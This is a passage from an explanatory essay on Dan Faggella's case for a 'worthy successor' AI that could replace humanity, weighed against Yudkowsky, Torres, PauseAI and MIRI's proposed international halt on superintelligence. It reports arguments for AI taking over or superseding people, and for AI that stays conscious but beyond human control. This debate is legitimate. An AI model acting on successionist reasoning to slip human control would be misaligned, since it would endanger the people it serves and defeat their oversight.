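Vox also argues against keeping humanity as it is. It finds Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human" insufficient, arguing that people have always remade themselves. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are changing how we pay attention. Vox calls for a new humanism that would let people transform themselves but have them judge each change by what they want to become. Yudkowsky could accept most of this, but Faggella would probably object that it still makes human wishes the measure of everything.

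### Whether replacement wrongs the living

Killing people wrongs them, and creating many happy machines afterwards would not compensate them. Faggella's phrase about bowing out suggests something gentler, such as a population that shrinks over generations because people have fewer children or choose to become something else. It is much less clear whom that would wrong.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would resist both. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. They would consider an AI successor only if some other threat, such as climate change or an incurable virus, brought humanity close to extinction. They treat a successor as a fallback in case humans die out, while Faggella treats it more as a reason for humans to step aside.

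A comment on *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong critique of successionism, defends replacement with the example of a forest where wolves and bears roam but never attack people. The commenter would welcome it replacing many poorer forests, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value too. The same thought applies to minds. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a civilisation spread across the stars could leave us our planet and give up almost none of its energy. A successor with great moral value would need a remarkable reason to refuse, and most people would take its refusal as evidence that it wasn't worthy after all.

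Faggella has a psychological explanation for why people resist the subject. He told Koetsier that even experts who work closely with AI like to picture their children taking the grandchildren to the family lake house, and that few of them can bear to stare into the void. That may explain why they avoid thinking about AGI, but wanting that future for one's grandchildren is not a factual error, and someone who had thought about AGI for years might want it just as much.

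### The charge of pro-extinctionism

Some critics see the dispute as one between two ways of getting rid of humanity. Truthdig's essay calls Faggella an outright extinctionist and accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a similar wish. It distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no posthuman descendants. The essay claims that Yudkowsky and Soares object only to final extinction. A commenter on a post by Haggstrom makes the same accusation against the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

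Torres almost certainly wrote both. The essay's author claims credit for "TESCREAL", a label that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced for a family of futurist ideologies, and the commenter links to Torres's website when citing their own articles. Together with Torres's essay on the word "successionism", the two pieces amount to one critic's sustained case rather than the independent verdicts of several people.

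Part of that case is right. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism didn't worry him: "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better." He has also wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once people could have transhuman ones. Someone who values *Homo sapiens* for its own sake has reason to be alarmed by this. Readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could also conclude that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares never want superintelligence, whereas MIRI wrote in a 2024 report that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic".

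But Truthdig goes too far when it concludes that the outcome is the same either way. It emphasizes Yudkowsky's musing that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park. In the same conversation, he saw a case for letting living people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to eliminate them. For someone alive today, dying in an AI takeover is very different from declining an upgrade, even if our species eventually ends in both cases.

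Torres argues more convincingly in the comment that good intentions may not matter, because in a world run by digital minds, biological people would lose their influence and eventually disappear, whatever anyone had promised them. Faggella more or less agrees, saying that humanity will fade out after AGI. Soares disagrees, and thinks an aligned AGI might set up some guardrails and then hand many of the choices about the future back to people. If Torres and Faggella are right, the future in which rich AI minds exist alongside humans is only a stage on the way to the one without humans. Torres concludes that nobody should ever build superintelligence, while Faggella concludes that we should take great care over what we build.

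## Pausing AI, and what a pause would be for

Deciding very carefully what to build takes time, and companies racing each other to AGI don't have much of it. Pause advocates want governments to make the companies take that time. Faggella would also like a slower race, but he may not support the same laws, or want those laws lifted for the same reasons.

### What the pause advocates propose

PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty against training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Large training runs and new model releases would need approval from an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Work on narrow systems, such as those that spot cancer in scans, could continue. The pause would end when people knew how to build stronger systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and it would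 be permanent if alignment turned out to be impossible.

The proposal dates from October 2024, and its limit is now out of date. The leading models of late 2026 are far more powerful than GPT-4, so a government that adopted the limit now would ban the training of models much weaker than those already on sale.

MIRI's governance team has worked out in more detail what a halt would require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) discuss the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. They don't specify who would enforce the prohibition.

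Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to enforce a pause. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24, would have been over the limit. People could keep using existing AI. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and then any other means the coalition had to disrupt its work.

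The coalition would also ban some research, which is probably the hardest part to accept. Each year, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the 16-chip limit to about five chips after a year and one chip after two and a half years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work and think it would be wrong even if it did, so they would rather stop the research.

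MIRI expects the halt to last for decades if necessary, but it is not proposing a permanent ban, as the word "premature" in the proposal's title implies. It suggests that before lifting the halt, governments might look for alignment researchers with a years-long record of solving problems, agreement that their methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence.

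Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. PauseAI's organisers hope to create it by building a worldwide public movement, a strategy they defend in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes a slowdown instead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, arguing that people can slow it but can't prevent it.

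### What Faggella has said about slowing down

Faggella has long held a similar view. *The International Governance of AI* describes technology as a sped-up form of evolution, which people may be able to slow but not stop. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, because it treats Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion in OpenAI as the start of a race and expects super-powerful AI between 2040 and 2060. He argues that countries will fall into an arms race by default and that a war in the age of AGI could wipe out humanity. To prevent this, he wants a global body that would set standards for developing AI and catch anyone stockpiling it or building it recklessly.

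He goes a little further in Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, where he imagines an international body that could declare some technologies "unsafe for now" and monitor companies and countries to make sure nobody released them. This would effectively be a pause on those technologies, but he doesn't call for a halt to advanced AI as a whole.

When he spoke to Koetsier in early 2024, Faggella chose the middle row of his own matrix, "collaborative", which relies on treaties and bodies like the United Nations. The stricter row, "controlled", means very tight national and international regulation, and clearly includes MIRI's agreement. Faggella warned that tight control risks authoritarianism. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but they think the race is more dangerous in this respect too, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people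 in charge of a superintelligence.

In the same interview, Faggella said that if all progress in hardware and software stopped that day, the world still wouldn't have seen even 2% of what existing AI could do to an industry like insurance. He was talking about how slowly big companies change and wasn't recommending a pause, but a pause advocate could use the point to argue that a pause would sacrifice less than people fear.

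Faggella supports shared rules and, as he told *Wired* in June 2025, slower progress, which is less than a general halt. His policy has changed little over the years, but his estimate of how much time is left seems to have changed a lot. When Koetsier ended their conversation by looking ahead to the next 5 to 30 years, Faggella replied that we might have only two or three. No statement by him about PauseAI itself is readily available, and it's unclear whether he signed the 2025 statement.

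Faggella's governance essays partly answer the complaint that his definition of a worthy successor gives ordinary people no say, since he wants the global public to help choose which futures to aim for. But he also writes that agreement on those futures is "probably impossible", and he doesn't say what should happen if nobody agrees. Pause advocates say nobody should build a successor until people do agree. Faggella needs either to accept that or to explain who may go ahead without agreement.

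### Augmenting people first

Faggella has given a good deal of time on his podcast to people who want to stop or delay AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, appeared in The Trajectory's *The Case for a Pause Before We Birth AGI*. Three more followed in the winter of 2024–25, in the series on governing AGI.

Andrea Miotti appeared first, on 27 December 2024, in The Trajectory's *A Human-First AI Future*. He runs the campaign group ControlAI and, according to the Future of Life Institute, advocates a global ban on AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. But his plan, outlined in the notes to *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, still includes advanced AI. It moves from safety to stability and then to a "flourishing" phase with transformative AI that engineers have designed to be safe.

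Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, followed on 10 January 2025 in The Trajectory's *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*. One listener, commenting on LessWrong, found the first half irritating because Leahy and Faggella argued about the nature of ethics "despite having nearly identical positions". The listener thought Leahy was very good in the second half on how societies change their minds.

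Yudkowsky's interview came out two weeks later. He treats a pause as a way to gain time that someone then has to use. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) explains that Yudkowsky suggests making people more intelligent as a main way, perhaps the main way, to avoid extinction by AGI, assuming that something has already delayed AGI for a while. The delay would be unstable, so the smarter people would need to solve the problem before the delay ended.

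Listeners discussed the interview on LessWrong under the heading *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*. Judging by their comments, Yudkowsky complained that people are too optimistic to get something as hard as alignment right on the first try. Smarter people might notice sooner that a plan was going to fail. They would also be human, and one commenter described the choice as between a "supergenius non-social alien" and many human geniuses. Mistakes would also unfold more slowly, since a gifted person can't copy herself a million times in a few hours.

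One sceptic asked why someone with an IQ of 200 should be able to control an AI with an IQ of 400 if someone with an IQ of 80 couldn't control the person with 200. Another commenter replied that the person wouldn't have to control the AI if they could design one that shared humanity's goals. This commenter liked Yudkowsky's account of the problem but not his solution, and suggested that an organisation built around extreme caution might correct for overoptimism while giving up less.

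Time is the bigger problem. A commenter whose company works on gene editing guessed that it would be five to eight years before anyone could produce exceptionally gifted children, who would then need decades to grow up. Another commenter could barely see how to get a ban at all, let alone one that kept reckless developers from building AGI for ten or twenty years. Brain implants for adults might be quicker, but a third commenter objected that any silicon good enough to help a brain that much could be made into a superintelligence without the brain. If the gene-editing estimate is roughly right, Yudkowsky's plan needs a halt about as long as the one MIRI proposes.

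The Trajectory's notes on the episode don't include Faggella's opinion of the plan, but elsewhere he has described a different use for augmentation. Yudkowsky wants augmented humans to design the AI, whereas Faggella thinks of them more as a step on the way to it. He told Koetsier that connecting brains to machines might be part of how people reach AGI, and might help to make it conscious. After that, he doesn't see many ways for us to stay relevant. He pointed out that nobody lets goldfinches decide where the sewers go, and he expects to be about as useful to a mind the size of a planet.

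Faggella also sees augmentation itself as a danger. In his governance essays, he worries that countries will race to enhance their citizens as well as their machines, and he wants the same international body to decide which enhancements are too risky for now. Yudkowsky's proposal to use augmentation as a way out of the AGI problem would therefore need that body's approval.

### Different conditions for ending a pause

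Someone who wants a worthy successor could vote for the same pause as a member of PauseAI but disagree about when to lift it. The table shows how each might react if researchers could prove certain things about a new superintelligence. The answers are inferences from each side's stated conditions, and the last column describes a hypothetical supporter of Faggella's goal.

| What researchers can prove about the AI | PauseAI | 2025 statement | MIRI's agreement | Someone who wants a worthy successor |
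|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can control it, but it isn't conscious | Lift, under democratic control | Lift, with public support | Lift, if misuse is also under control | Keep, or allow it only as a tool |
| It wants what humanity wants, but nobody can control it | Keep | Keep | Perhaps lift | Lift only if it is also worthy |
| It is conscious and keeps developing, but doesn't care what people want | Keep | Keep | Keep | Perhaps lift |

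The alliance would end over the kind of AI in the bottom row, which could be everything Faggella hopes for and still fail every test the pause advocates have set. The middle row shows a smaller disagreement among the pause advocates, because MIRI cares most about whether an AI's goals are right, while PauseAI and the signatories of the 2025 statement also want people to stay in control of it.

Nobody can prove any of these things yet, and people agree less about how to test for consciousness than about how to test for obedience. Someone who supports Faggella's goal and takes his conditions seriously might therefore want a longer pause than PauseAI does.

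### Whether a successionist has reason to wait

If human survival isn't the final goal, any delay may seem hard to justify. Each year of waiting is another year without the better minds, and the usual reason to wait, that people might die, no longer has priority.

But the loss from waiting is tiny. Suppose a worthy successor would flourish for a billion years. A 20-year pause would take away one fifty-millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting such a successor by even one in a million. People who care mainly about those now alive have more reason to hurry, because about 60 million people die every year and a safe AGI might save many of them.

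A better argument against waiting is that the pause might go permanently wrong. One LessWrong commenter feared that a pause lasting generations would give North Korean-style dictatorships time to spread, and that surveillance technology would make them impossible to remove. Another saw no good reason to think today's technology favours autocracy, and expected AGI to concentrate power far more. If the chance of a worthy successor is 10% without a pause and 30% after one, and a pause that goes permanently wrong counts as worth nothing, then pausing is better as long as the chance of its going wrong is below two in three. If a pause would raise the chance of a worthy successor only from 60% to 70%, the limit falls to one in seven. So a successionist's view of pausing should depend mostly on how good an AI they expect the race to produce.

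Faggella told Koetsier that a worthy successor won't come automatically, which puts him closer to the first case. But his essay on international governance raises the possibility that an uncontrolled race, and the conflict that followed, might produce an AI far better able to survive, learn and fill the galaxy than a careful process would. He adds that nobody can tell which path would lead to less suffering. He lists this among the challenges to his plan but doesn't answer it. The obvious answer is that a race selects for power and survival, while he also wants the successor to be conscious, and companies have little reason to build consciousness.

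He could also reply that people would use the pause to work out what makes a mind conscious and how to recognise consciousness in a machine. MIRI's agreement would allow much of that work, including neuroscience and experiments on small AI systems. But researchers would eventually want to test their theory by building a candidate for a conscious machine, which would almost certainly require a training run far above the agreement's limit. They would have to wait until the coalition thought the run was safe, however good their theory was.
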